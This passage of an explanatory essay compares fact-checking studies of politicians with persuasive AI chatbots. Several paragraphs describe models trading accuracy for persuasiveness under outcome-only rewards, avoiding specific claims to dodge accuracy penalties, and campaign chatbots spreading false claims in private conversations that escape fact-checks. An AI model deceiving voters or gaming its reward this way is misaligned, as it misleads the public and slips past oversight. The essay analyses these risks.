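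Trump supporters tended to rate the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the FBI statistics, even though they had changed their beliefs to match the figures.

The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, after Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half the participants read a correction saying that unemployment had fallen and each state had gained 70,000 jobs over the previous year. The correction made both candidates' supporters more accurate about unemployment but had no detectable effect on their views of the candidates.

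In both cases, the fact-checkers addressed claims that Trump had implied. His convention speech didn't directly state that crime had risen, and his debate answer didn't mention the unemployment rate. An automated checker that assessed only the literal meaning of each sentence might have missed both claims.

### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

Even if voters mostly forgive them, politicians may fear fact-checks. In the months before the election, Nyhan and Reifler sent three letters to about a third of the state legislators in their study. The letters reminded legislators that PolitiFact operated in their state, described how a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election, and gave two examples of "Pants on Fire" ratings. Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest received nothing.

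| Outcome | Warned legislators | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy questioned in the media | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Either | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The warnings cut the combined rate by 55%, but the counts were small: 5 legislators were criticised in the warned group and 22 among those not warned. Nyhan and Reifler report a one-sided p-value of .028, which would be about .056 in the more usual two-sided test. Six more criticised legislators in the warned group would have erased the difference in rates.

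If the effect is real, the threat of exposure caused it, because legislators who knew only that researchers were studying them did no better than those who received no letter. The letters worked like the penalty on false claims in a model's reward, except that they made politicians expect worse consequences for such claims. They didn't reduce legislators' news coverage or the number of pages on their websites. Legislators may still have made fewer specific claims, as some models do when developers reward accuracy. The researchers didn't measure whether the warned legislators became less persuasive.

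### Checks that a private conversation lacks

Human persuaders seem to face a version of the same tradeoff. A campaign that tests 20 adverts and keeps the one that wins the most votes uses the same signal as an outcome-only reward, and the French and American experiments suggest that voters punish inaccuracy little or not at all. Humans have less opportunity than models to make false claims in a conversation because they make so few claims. But none of these experiments measured how people's accuracy changes as they become more persuasive, so we don't know how steep the human tradeoff is.

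Politicians also face rivals and fact-checkers who look for false claims. A rival can answer a false claim in the same debate, and a fact-checker's verdict on an advert can apply to everyone who saw it. A chatbot may say something different to every voter, so a verdict on one conversation may not apply to the next, and voters are unlikely to spot the false claims by themselves.

Reputation could still restrain chatbots because, Stafford argues, people will trust models less if they prove unreliable. But in Jones and colleagues' experiment, an assistant that was always wrong lost its influence only when participants learned the correct answers. A campaign can also retire a chatbot after the election and launch another under a new name, avoiding the consequences that a friend would later face for giving bad advice.

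Canvassers' doorstep conversations are private, like chatbot conversations, but they usually leave no transcript. A company that stores its chatbot's conversations could run a fact-checker over all of them, though outsiders would learn the results only if the company published them.
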